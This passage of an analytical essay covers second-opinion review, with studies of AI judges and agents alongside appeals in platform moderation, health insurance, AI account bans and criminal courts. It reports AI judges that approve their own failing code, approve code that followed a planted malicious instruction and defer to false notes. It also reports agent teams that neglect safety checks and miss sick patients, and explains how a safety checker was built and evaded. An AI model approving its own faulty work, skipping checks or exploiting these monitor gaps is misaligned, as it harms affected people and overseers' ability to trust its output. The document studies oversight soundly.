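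Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's judgement from its internal numbers. When two models were compared, the less accurate one disagreed with only about two fifths of the other's mistakes on average. They agreed on the rest, so comparing their judgements could not distinguish those mistakes from correct answers they agreed on.

The overlap can be worse when a model judges its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether code would pass particular tests, then ran the code to check the verdicts. Eight of the 12 were clearly more likely to judge that failing code would pass when they had written it themselves. GPT-5, the most accurate judge, was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with other models'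 code. This could happen without favouritism, because a model that misreads a problem while writing the code may misread it again while judging it.

### Teams in which nobody checks

Adding a reviewer can also change how carefully everyone else checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, in which one agent managed eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught 95% of cases and kept costs below a set limit. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

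With three of the five models tested, the teams' software caught far fewer cases than the single agents'. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 for two versions of Claude Opus, and 5 or less for the other two models. The teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they noticed. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, a news recommender, they explained much less.

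Srinivasan and colleagues found that ordinary review did not reliably help. They tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager, and then told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one agent responsible for overall safety, with permission to change any file, worked better, and combining that with a written safety specification was the most reliable. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

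A review layer can make up for some of this kind of slackening, but shared errors reduce how much. Suppose a flag-only reviewer misses 20% of the harmful cases it judges afresh. If it never repeats the first verdict, the first reviewer's miss rate could rise from 10% to 50% before the pair missed more than the first reviewer used to miss alone. If it repeats half the first verdicts, the limit is about 17%.

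### Hiding the first verdict

The obvious remedy for deference is to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on 222 business messages that an older classifier had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the mistakes when it saw no earlier verdict, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label as an earlier verdict. That corresponds to an r of about 0.48.

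Copying was rarer on easier material. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 other messages correctly unaided. When shown a wrong label for each, it changed its answer to match in 17 cases (10%). The researchers had assigned these labels arbitrarily, whereas the wrong labels in the first set were real mistakes and probably more plausible. The difference in copying fits the worry that reviewers defer most where a second opinion would be most useful.

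Hiding the older classifier's label left most of the shared mistakes in place. GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistake 82% of the time when it saw the label and 66% of the time when it didn't. Instructing the model to ignore earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on messages the classifier had labelled correctly, but it failed on a separate scoring task. Telling the model to reason step by step didn't reliably help on either task.

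A reviewer can be misled even when it has access to the evidence. In Brown, Pahwa and colleagues' *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges could run code and query databases to check whether an agent had finished its task. A false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In most cases where the note misled the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note.

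Notes that reported failure usually did more damage than notes that reported success. Human readers of mammograms show a similar asymmetry. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women screened in England, where some centres hid the first reader's opinion from the second. For women at their first screening, these were the second reader's estimated recall rates:

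| First reader's decision | Opinion visible | Opinion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| No recall | 2.3% | 2.3% |

In the formula, r was about 0.16 after a recall and close to zero otherwise. If this pattern holds generally, deference weakens clear-only review more than flag-only review, because a clear-only reviewer only reviews cases that have already been blocked. Two studies, one of software and one of people, are weak evidence for a general rule.

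Centres that hid the first reader's opinion recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration (3.96% compared with 4.16%), with no clear change in cancers found. Part of the difference must come from the centres themselves, because their first readers also recalled fewer women, and a first reader has no earlier opinion to see. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study without arbitration, in which hiding the first opinion raised the share of cancers caught from 76% to 83% but led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

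A one-way appeal layer can't fully hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second. A second reviewer that can only clear blocked cases receives only those cases, so it can infer that verdict unless the system mixes in some allowed ones.

The first reviewer's verdict can also influence the second through the evidence, even when the verdict itself is hidden. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, audited a system for spotting illegal Bitcoin transactions, in which one AI agent gathers evidence and another model judges it. When the researchers removed an earlier risk score from the judge's prompt, one model flagged every transaction. Another still flagged legal transactions more often if they had received a high score. The agent gathering the evidence had seen the score and investigated differently as a result. A simple statistical model could tell high-scored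 cases from low-scored ones about 80% of the time, using details such as the number of wallets the agent looked up.

Hiding a correct verdict deprives the second reviewer of useful information. Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures reduced the harm from false notes but also prevented some of the corrections that accurate notes would have produced.

### Using a different model

Models from different companies make somewhat less similar errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first probe and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn far more by measuring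 the pair it intends to use than by checking who made each model.

The formula shows why the gain is small. The reviewers who miss 10% and 20% of harmful cases, with a correlation of 0.36, have a combined FNR of 6.3%. Replacing the second with an equally good model from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers the FNR to 5.1%. If the replacement misses 25%, the FNR falls only to 5.9%. Keeping the original family but reducing the second model's miss rate to 15% gives 5.4%.

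Anthropic's testers are an extreme case. Their errors had a correlation of only about 0.09 with the classifier's, well below the usual figure for two language models, but they added almost nothing because they missed 86% of the commands.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Hiding the author's name seems to do little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges favoured their own answers whether or not they saw the names, and showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%.

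A second review can still correct errors when it shares the first one's model. Auto mode's second review reverses about 95% of the wrong blocks, even though it uses the same model and material as the first. Many of those blocks occur because the first review is quick and cautious. A second review can correct such mistakes more easily than those caused by gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

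A reviewer that reads the agent's whole conversation adopts the agent's view of events. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions, either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up to the model's own earlier turn. Models tended to rate the same action as safer in the follow-up. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Developers can easily address the bias by presenting the action in a new conversation. But tests that use other models' actions can miss it, because it is strongest when a model judges what it has just produced.

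Auto mode goes further by removing the agent's explanations and tool outputs from what the checker sees. This keeps out persuasion and hostile text, and it also made the checker better at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and less influenced by the agent's framing.

The drawback is that the checker can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. It will also miss a plan that appears only in the agent's reasoning if each action looks harmless. A separate monitor that reads the reasoning could catch such a plan, and auto mode could catch an agent that hides its reasoning but attempts a forbidden action.

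After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past the checker, Anthropic gave it some of the missing context about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or has unsaved changes, but still withheld the agent's commentary. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved checker caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

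## Who can ask for a review

Even a careful and independent reviewer can correct only the mistakes that reach it. Cases arrive in three ways. A rule can refer them automatically, as when Claude Code's checker looks again at everything its first pass would block. An organisation can pick them at random, or someone who objects to a decision can complain. Complaints save the organisation work because other people find the cases, but they bring in only the mistakes that somebody notices, cares about and has the right to challenge.

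### Appeals as a way of finding mistakes

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains why a court system might rely on complaints. The losing party often knows whether the court got the case wrong. If appealing costs something, and the higher court tends to recognise mistakes, people who were wronged will find an appeal worthwhile and the others won't.

Let V be what winning an appeal is worth to the person who brings it and c what the appeal costs them. The reviewer reverses a mistaken decision with probability p and a correct one with the smaller probability q. Only people who were wronged gain by appealing when:

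q × V < c < p × V

In an invented example, winning an appeal is worth $1,000, and the reviewer lifts 80% of wrong blocks and 10% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $800 on average to someone wrongly blocked and $100 to someone rightly blocked. If appealing costs $300 in time and fees, only the wrongly blocked will appeal. If 50 of 1,000 blocks are wrong, the reviewer reads those 50 and lifts 40. A random sample of 50 blocks would include two or three wrong ones on average.

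If appeals were free, all 1,000 people might as well appeal. The reviewer would lift the same 40 wrong blocks, but also 95 correct ones. If an appeal cost more than $800, nobody would file one, and all 50 wrong blocks would stand.

Shavell concluded that adding appeals can be a better use of money than improving every trial, since the higher court hears only a fraction of cases. The argument also explains why the disappointed party has the right to start an appeal, rather than the higher court, which doesn't know where the mistakes are.

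The sorting is much less clean in practice. Shavell (2010) reports in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that about three quarters of appeals in the United States fail. One reason is that appellants don't pay the other side's costs or the court's, so they appeal more often than is worthwhile for society. Shavell suggests offering them a cheaper preliminary review. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a reversal is worth $250,000, and a $20,000 preliminary review reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. With those figures, the preliminary review is the best choice when the initial chance of reversal is between about 23% and 69%. Weaker cases should stop, and stronger ones should go straight to a full appeal.

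*Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (Shavell 1996) discusses another of Shavell's assumptions, that appeal judges look only at what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. Without this assumption, the sorting could break down. If only wronged people appealed, a judge who knew this could grant every appeal without reading it, and then everyone would have a reason to appeal.

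### Why missed harms bring fewer complaints

Shavell's argument applies fairly well to wrong blocks. A user whose post disappears, or whose request an AI model refuses, usually finds out at once and knows what the post or request was for.

Someone harmed when a system wrongly allows something may never learn that there was a decision to challenge. If an AI service helps a fraudster write convincing messages, the victim sees only the messages. A person whose private photographs circulate in a closed group can't report posts that they can't see. The only person certain to know about the decision is the user who got what they wanted, and that user won't complain.

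Whether people ask for a review also depends on how much they stand to gain. If a misleading post costs each of 10,000 readers $1, and complaining takes $5 worth of time, no reader gains by complaining, although the total harm is $10,000. A wrong block usually affects one person, who has a stronger reason to act. A rightly blocked user may have more to gain from an appeal than an innocent one. With the same 10% chance of a mistaken reversal, a fraudster who expects to make $10,000 from an account would find it worth spending $300 on an appeal.

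An organisation that learns about its mistakes through complaints tends to hear more about wrong blocks than about missed harms, even when it lets people complain about both.

### The Oversight Board's two kinds of appeal

The Oversight Board opened to the public in October 2020, and since April 2021 it has heard both requests to restore a post and requests to remove one. It is hard to tell how often people use the newer option, requesting removal. The *2024 Annual Report* counts 558,235 appeals for the year, a third more than in 2023, but does not separate the two kinds. It breaks down only the appeals to restore by policy, and bullying and harassment was the largest category at 22%.

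The Board issued 65 decisions that year, about one for every 8,600 appeals, so nearly everyone who appeals gets no decision from the Board. A decision can still affect other people, because Meta must respond publicly to the policy recommendations that come with it. But the outcomes of 65 selected cases are weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong, in either direction.

Meta also takes reports from "Trusted Partners", a network of charities, humanitarian agencies and researchers in 113 countries. These groups can notice harm to people who wouldn't find or report it themselves. According to the Oversight Board, Meta resolved 81% of their cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier, while handling four times as much content.

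The Board's early cases concerned individual posts, though losing an account can matter more than losing a post. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta announced that the Board would examine for the first time the company's approach to disabling accounts.

### Complaint rights in the European Union

European law gives people on both sides of a moderation decision the right to complain. Under Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), online platforms must let people complain about moderation decisions electronically and free of charge for at least six months. The text, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, covers users whose content or account a platform has restricted, as well as "individuals or entities that have submitted a notice", meaning people and organisations that reported something and disagree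 with the platform's response.

Article 21 lets the same people take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage with that body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling.

These rights apply to a missed harm only after someone has sent a notice, because until then there is no decision to contest. Even where the right exists, an appeal may have little chance of success. *Report Appeals*, published by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists 161 appeals in the first half of 2025 against the company's decisions on past reports. The company classed 159 as invalid, rejected two and approved none.

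Users complain to platforms far more often than they take disputes to outside bodies. The European Commission said in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million decisions through internal systems since the law took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. The certified bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Most disputes are about companies' own rules, since platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in that half-year under their terms and conditions.

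### What Appeals Centre Europe found

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It checks whether the platform followed its own policies. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report*.

The Centre made about 10,300 decisions, but it examined the content in only 2,907 of them. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the material, and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Those rulings don't show whether the platform was right, and counting them would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

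| Subject of dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned | Overturn rate | Default rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed | 591 | 306 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Content left up | 2,160 | 1,350 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Account suspended | under 150 | about a third | 35% | about 5,000 |

Default rulings are less common for content left up because the Centre can often follow a link to the post. Once a platform has removed a post or an account, usually only the platform can supply it. The people with the strongest reason to complain, those whose posts or accounts were removed, therefore depend most on the platform's cooperation. Of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100.

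The Appeals Centre Europe figures don't support reading the table as evidence that platforms make more mistakes when they leave content up than when they remove it. Two thirds of the reviewed disputes about content left up concerned hate speech, and the Centre overturned 70% of those decisions. In the roughly 720 other cases it overturned 48%, slightly less than the rate for removals.

Organisations that look for hate speech brought many of these disputes. Three of them, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, account for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases. The Centre sided with the three groups 68% of the time, and with digiQ, the Slovak group, 84% of the time. digiQ reported mostly posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms hadn't assessed. Such groups partly solve the problem of victims who don't know or don't complain. But they also choose their cases, and a group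 that reports only clear violations should win most of its disputes however well the platform handles everything else.

Winning a dispute often changes little. The Centre knows of only a handful of cases among those 1,000 in which the platform carried out its decision. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts. The Centre had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report and ruled against Meta in every one, but several of the posts were still online.

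### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

American health insurance offers a rare chance to compare appeals with a random sample of the same kind of decision. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the US government pays to cover people on Medicare, its programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. These plans often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment. A mistaken denial is a wrong block, which the patient or doctor can appeal.

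KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part that year. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

Those figures alone barely constrain the error rate. Successful appeals reversed about 9% of all denials. If every reversal was right and every unappealed denial was also right, about 9% of denials were wrong. If unappealed denials were instead wrong as often as appealed ones, about 81% of all denials were wrong.

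Reviewing a random sample of denials can narrow the estimate of how many were wrong. In 2022 HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, published a review of 250 denials sampled from one week of June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. It found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those they appealed.

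Together, the 2019 figures give a rough test of Shavell's argument. Of every 1,000 denials, about 130 were wrong, patients or doctors appealed 75, and insurers reversed about 60. If the appeal decisions were all correct, people appealed about 46% of the wrong denials and only 2% of the right ones. That is strong sorting, as Shavell's model predicts, but more than half of the wrong denials still stood because nobody appealed them.

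The comparison isn't exact, but its problems are too small to explain the gap between 13% and 80%. A sample of 250 has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor supplies a missing document, so the first denial may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had.

If 13% of the denials in 2024 were also wrong, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 of the roughly 49 million requests that deserved approval, a false-positive rate of about 1%. The same system can therefore have an overturn rate of 81%, a 13% share of wrong denials and a false-positive rate of 1%.

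Newer data show a lower overturn rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. The new figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so they aren't clear evidence of a change.

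The step after an appeal can also affect the rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Plans under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, reversed 47% of appealed denials, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace reversed 43%. Neither has this automatic step. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers check their denials more carefully at the first appeal.

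Overturn rates vary just as widely within Medicare Advantage. For admissions to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, patients and providers appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals, according to a summary by the medical association PALTmed (2026). For inpatient rehabilitation, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives an overall overturn rate of 43%, with individual insurers ranging from 14% to 86%. We can't tell from the overturn rate whether an insurer at 86% makes more mistakes at first or is more willing to admit them.

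All these appeals concern denials. A patient whose insurer mistakenly approves an unnecessary treatment has no reason to appeal, so even a complete record of appeals would contain nothing about wrong approvals.

### Appeals against bans from AI services

Companies that run AI models ban accounts for breaking their rules, and banned users can usually appeal. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier counts cover late 2024 (Anthropic, February 2025) and the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025).

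| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |

About 3% or 4% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeed, compared with about 80% in Medicare Advantage. The bans may well be more accurate than insurers' denials, but the gap could also reflect differences in who appeals. A medical appeal takes a doctor's time, which discourages hopeless ones, whereas a banned spammer can ask for an account back with little effort. In the invented example of 1,000 blocks, making appeals free cut their success rate from 80% to 13.5%, even though the first decisions were the same.

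A low rate could also mean that reviewers reject valid appeals. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a support representative confirmed that a known problem had deactivated some accounts by mistake, and a user complained that OpenAI was denying appeals without explanation. One forum thread doesn't show how many people had this experience.

Companies can find mistaken bans without any complaint. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI restored access to a group of wrongly suspended users within about three hours of starting to investigate, according to a copy of its status notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). A count of successful appeals would not include corrections like these.

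OpenAI's public totals are less informative than Anthropic's. The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests and child-safety reports, not bans or appeals, though it publishes separate spreadsheets on complaints in the European Union. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 says that people who lose an account can generally appeal and that a human agent reviews the appeal.

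Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's appeal process does much about harmful use that the company has allowed. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that anyone can report harmful content and that OpenAI will reverse a penalty if the user's appeal succeeds. It describes no appeal for someone whose report OpenAI rejects. European law may give that person a right to complain, but only about services the law covers, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that it covers only some parts of Claude.ai.

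Reports may go unanswered. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used it to discuss self-harm and eating disorders. Its researchers reported harmful replies through OpenAI's form, and the group published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports from a group that campaigns against such companies are weak evidence of how OpenAI treats reports in general. But the researchers had an advantage over most victims because they knew exactly what the model had written.

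### Age checks

An age check can also work as a one-way appeal. From July 2026, Anthropic asks some personal account holders for photo identification and a selfie when it suspects abuse or underage use, according to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026). An adult whom the company has mistaken for a child can use the documents to prove their age.

The procedure starts only when Anthropic suspects that a user is a child, so it misses children whom Anthropic has mistaken for adults. Such a child isn't asked for identification and has no reason to reveal their age. A parent might object, but only after discovering that the child is using the service.

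Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 500 of them children, and its software flags 80% of the children and 5% of the adults as possible children. The service asks those 400 children and 475 adults for identification. If every adult complies and no child borrows a parent's documents, the check clears all 475 adults, but the 100 children the software didn't flag remain undetected. If a third of the flagged adults decline to show their documents, about 158 adults stay restricted, and the service can't distinguish them from children who have no proof of adulthood. If the service looked for the 100 undetected children by checking unflagged users at random, it would have to ask about 91 people for identification for each child it found.

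## What one-way appeals did in criminal courts

People who know their decisions may be appealed can change what they do. Criminal courts are a good place to look for this because many have had one-way appeals for generations. In the United States, where a jury's acquittal is final, defendants' appeals are clear-only review. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about how this affects judges and prosecutors, and they disagree even about which side it helps.

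### What American prosecutors can and can't appeal

The rule rests on the double jeopardy clause of the US Constitution, which forbids trying anyone twice for the same offence. The clause doesn't mention appeals. Steinglass's *The Justice System in Jeopardy* traces the ban to English common law, under which neither side could appeal a trial court's judgment. In 1892 the Supreme Court held that American prosecutors could appeal only where Congress had expressly allowed it, and in 1904 it ruled out appeals against acquittals. Congress later widened prosecutors' rights, and by 1971 it had allowed them every appeal the Constitution permits.

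The 1904 case came from the Philippines, then under American rule, and the Philippines still has one-way appeals. Tamase (2025), in *Asymmetric Appeals in Philippine Double Jeopardy Law*, argues that the country adopted them from the United States without examining them. Tamase also argues that the system is economically inefficient and that a ban on double jeopardy doesn't by itself require it.

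American courts have defended the ban mainly by citing the strain and expense of a second trial and the value of a final verdict. They also worry that prosecutors who have seen the defence's case in a first trial might convict an innocent person in a second. Steinglass finds these reasons unconvincing because courts set them aside in other situations. For example, the state can usually retry a defendant who agreed to end a trial early because of a mistake by the judge or prosecutor.

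The ban is also narrower than it sounds. These are the main federal rules, and many states have similar ones:

| Decision | Can the prosecution appeal? |
|---|---|
| Judge dismisses a charge or excludes important evidence before the trial | Yes |
| Judge acquits before the jury reaches a verdict | No |
| Jury acquits | No |
| Judge acquits after the jury has found the defendant guilty | Yes |
| Judge orders a new trial after a guilty verdict | Yes |
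| Judge passes a sentence that prosecutors consider unlawfully low | Yes |

Timing explains most of the table. Jeopardy begins when the jurors take their oath or, in a trial without a jury, when the judge starts hearing evidence. An appeal before that point can't lead to a second trial because the first hasn't begun. If the judge acquits after the jury has found the defendant guilty, a successful appeal restores the jury's verdict without a second trial.

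Prosecutors could appeal a judge's decision to throw out a weak case only if the judge made it after the verdict. A decision made before the verdict was final, even if the legal rulings behind it were "egregiously erroneous," a phrase the Federal Judicial Center quotes from a Supreme Court decision. In 2007 a committee on the federal court rules considered making judges wait for the verdict, but rejected the idea.

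Poulin (2008), in *Government Appeals in Criminal Cases*, calls the asymmetry in criminal appeals a myth. Besides ordinary appeals, prosecutors can ask a higher court for a writ of mandamus, an order telling a judge what to do. Poulin urges judges to settle legal questions before the trial or after the verdict, when prosecutors can appeal. If a judge acquits in bad faith to prevent an appeal, Poulin thinks the higher court should hear the case even though the ruling is labeled an acquittal.

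Poulin examined 310 appeals by federal prosecutors between 1980 and mid-2007 and found that 74% succeeded. But King and Heise, in *Appeals by the Prosecution*, point out that Poulin didn't explain how the cases were chosen, so they may not be typical. The success rate also doesn't account for mistakes that prosecutors had no power to appeal. Poulin shows that either side can seek review of many rulings, but a mistake made during a trial that ends in acquittal usually stands.

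### Judges who dislike being reversed

According to King and Heise, Stith (1990) suggested in *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases* that one-way appeals encourage trial judges to rule for defendants.

Suppose a man on trial for assault asks the judge to instruct the jury on self-defence. The judge is 80% sure that the law doesn't allow this on the facts. If she refuses, there is a 70% chance that the jury convicts, and he will then appeal. Her risk of reversal is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. If she agrees and the jury acquits, the prosecution can't appeal. If the jury convicts anyway, the defendant has no reason to complain about a ruling he asked for, so her risk of reversal on this point is zero. A judge who cared only about reversals would give the instruction, even though she thought it was probably wrong.

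Most judges presumably care about reaching the right result too, and that can pull the other way. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, model a decision-maker who has both motives and chooses how much effort to put into avoiding mistakes. Let H be the loss this person feels when a mistake goes uncorrected, z the loss from being reversed, and q the chance that a higher court corrects the mistake. Without appeals, each mistake costs the decision-maker H. With appeals, it costs:

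(1 − q)H + qz

If z is greater than H, appeals make mistakes worse for the decision-maker and encourage more care. If z is less than H, they encourage less care, because someone else will probably correct the mistake. In the model, more accurate courts also deter crime, which changes the mix of guilty and innocent defendants. Chopard and colleagues conclude that appeals can make final verdicts less accurate, even when only defendants can appeal.

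With one-way appeals, the formula applies only to wrongful convictions, and the judge's loss from a wrongful acquittal is still H. If H = 10 and q = 0.5, a judge who hates being reversed (z = 20) loses 15 from a wrongful conviction and 10 from a wrongful acquittal, and so has a reason to lean toward acquittal. A judge who hardly minds reversal (z = 2) loses only 6 from a wrongful conviction, and so has a reason to lean toward conviction. Stith's prediction therefore depends on the judge's motives as well as on the direction of the appeal.

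The second judge's attitude resembles the stricter first stage that makes clear-only review work well, though it may sound callous. A judge who fears reversal is more lenient, and so makes more wrongful acquittals, which nobody can correct.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 defendants are guilty. Trials normally convict 90% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. Everyone who can appeal does so, and the higher court overturns half the wrong verdicts it reviews and 5% of the right ones. If trials come to favour acquittal, they convict 80% of the guilty and 3% of the innocent, compared with 95% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent if they come to favour conviction.

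| Appeals | Trials | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 10 | 80 |
| By defendants | Normal | 5 | 116 |
| By defendants | Favour acquittal | 3 | 192 |
| By defendants | Favour conviction | 10 | 78 |
| By both sides | Normal | about 15 | 76 |

If trials stay the same, defendants' appeals halve the number of innocent people convicted and free 36 more guilty people. If trials shift toward acquittal, the number of additional guilty people freed rises to 112. If trials shift toward conviction, the final results are almost the same as with no appeals, even though the higher court overturns many convictions. Counting those reversals would make the appeals look useful, but they would only be undoing a shift that the appeals had caused.

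The last row illustrates the usual argument for barring prosecution appeals. These appeals put 190 correctly acquitted people at risk of conviction again, and the higher court convicts 5% of them by mistake. If prosecutors appealed only when they had good reason to think the acquittal was wrong, as in Shavell's model, far fewer innocent people would face that risk.

In real US trials, a jury usually decides guilt, and a reversal doesn't hurt jurors' careers. The judge affects the verdict indirectly, through rulings on evidence and jury instructions. Any tendency for judges to favour the defence should therefore be strongest when the judge can end the case personally or when a ruling during the trial is likely to decide it.

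King and Heise's figures at first seem to support Stith. In a national sample of state appeals decided in 2010, prosecutors won about 40% of the appeals they filed, and defendants won about 10% of theirs. If judges favoured defendants, prosecutors would have more mistakes to appeal and should win more often.

But prosecutors also choose their appeals more carefully. In federal courts, they withdrew more than half of the appeals they filed between 2011 and 2016. Convicted defendants have much less reason to hold back, and in the model in *The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026), they are also biased toward appealing. The sample has another problem as a test of Stith, because it consists of rulings that prosecutors were allowed to appeal, where judges could be reversed whichever side they ruled for. The bias should be strongest in rulings that prosecutors cannot appeal, which the sample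 excludes.

### Prosecutors with only one chance

Prosecutors, like judges, might adapt. Khanna (2001) argues in *How Does Double Jeopardy Help Defendants?* that prosecutors may spend more on a trial when they can't appeal an acquittal.

Suppose a conviction is worth 100 to the prosecution, and that an appeal after an acquittal would eventually produce one 20% of the time. Ignoring the expense of the appeal, the prosecution loses 80 by losing the trial, compared with 100 if it can't appeal. Without the appeal, work that raises the chance of conviction at trial by one percentage point is therefore worth 1 instead of 0.8, so some additional work, such as hiring another expert, becomes worth doing.

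Whether the extra spending hurts innocent defendants depends on what it buys. A DNA test could clear an innocent suspect as well as incriminate a guilty one, while a more persuasive expert might help convict both. Khanna says only that the spending may increase false convictions in some situations. It could also force defendants to spend more in response, which would undermine another common argument for the ban, that the ban saves defendants money.

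Garoupa and Rizzolli (2007) model the effects of double jeopardy in *Why Pro-Defendant Criminal Procedure Might Hurt the Innocent*. They find that it protects defendants in general but, under assumptions they call reasonable, harms innocent ones because prosecutors change their behaviour in response. They find the same for rules that make prosecutors disclose their evidence.

Prosecutors could also react in a way that helps the innocent. With only one chance, they might drop doubtful cases or wait for better evidence before charging anyone. A model that holds the number of prosecutions fixed leaves this out. Neither theory establishes how large these reactions are, and Khanna expects the overall effect to be quite small. Prosecutors often care a lot about winning the first trial whether or not they can appeal, and a 20% chance of rescuing the case later may not change their preparation much.

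Khanna instead argues that reducing mistakes may be the wrong justification for one-way appeals. A ban on appealing acquittals might do more good by restraining prosecutors who pursue someone for political reasons or to advance their own careers. Without the ban, an official who wanted to ruin an opponent could keep the case going for years after a jury had rejected it. The ban would have this benefit even if it didn't change how many innocent people were convicted.

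### Which way precedent moves

An appeal court's decision can also bind judges in later cases, so one-way appeals may gradually change the law. According to King and Heise, Stith expected the law to shift in defendants' favor.

Suppose trial judges misread a rule in the prosecution's favour as often as in the defence's. Convicted defendants appeal the mistakes that hurt them, and the higher court corrects those for everyone. Mistakes that favour the defence often end in acquittals that nobody can appeal, so other judges may keep repeating them. Over time, the remaining mistakes mostly help defendants.

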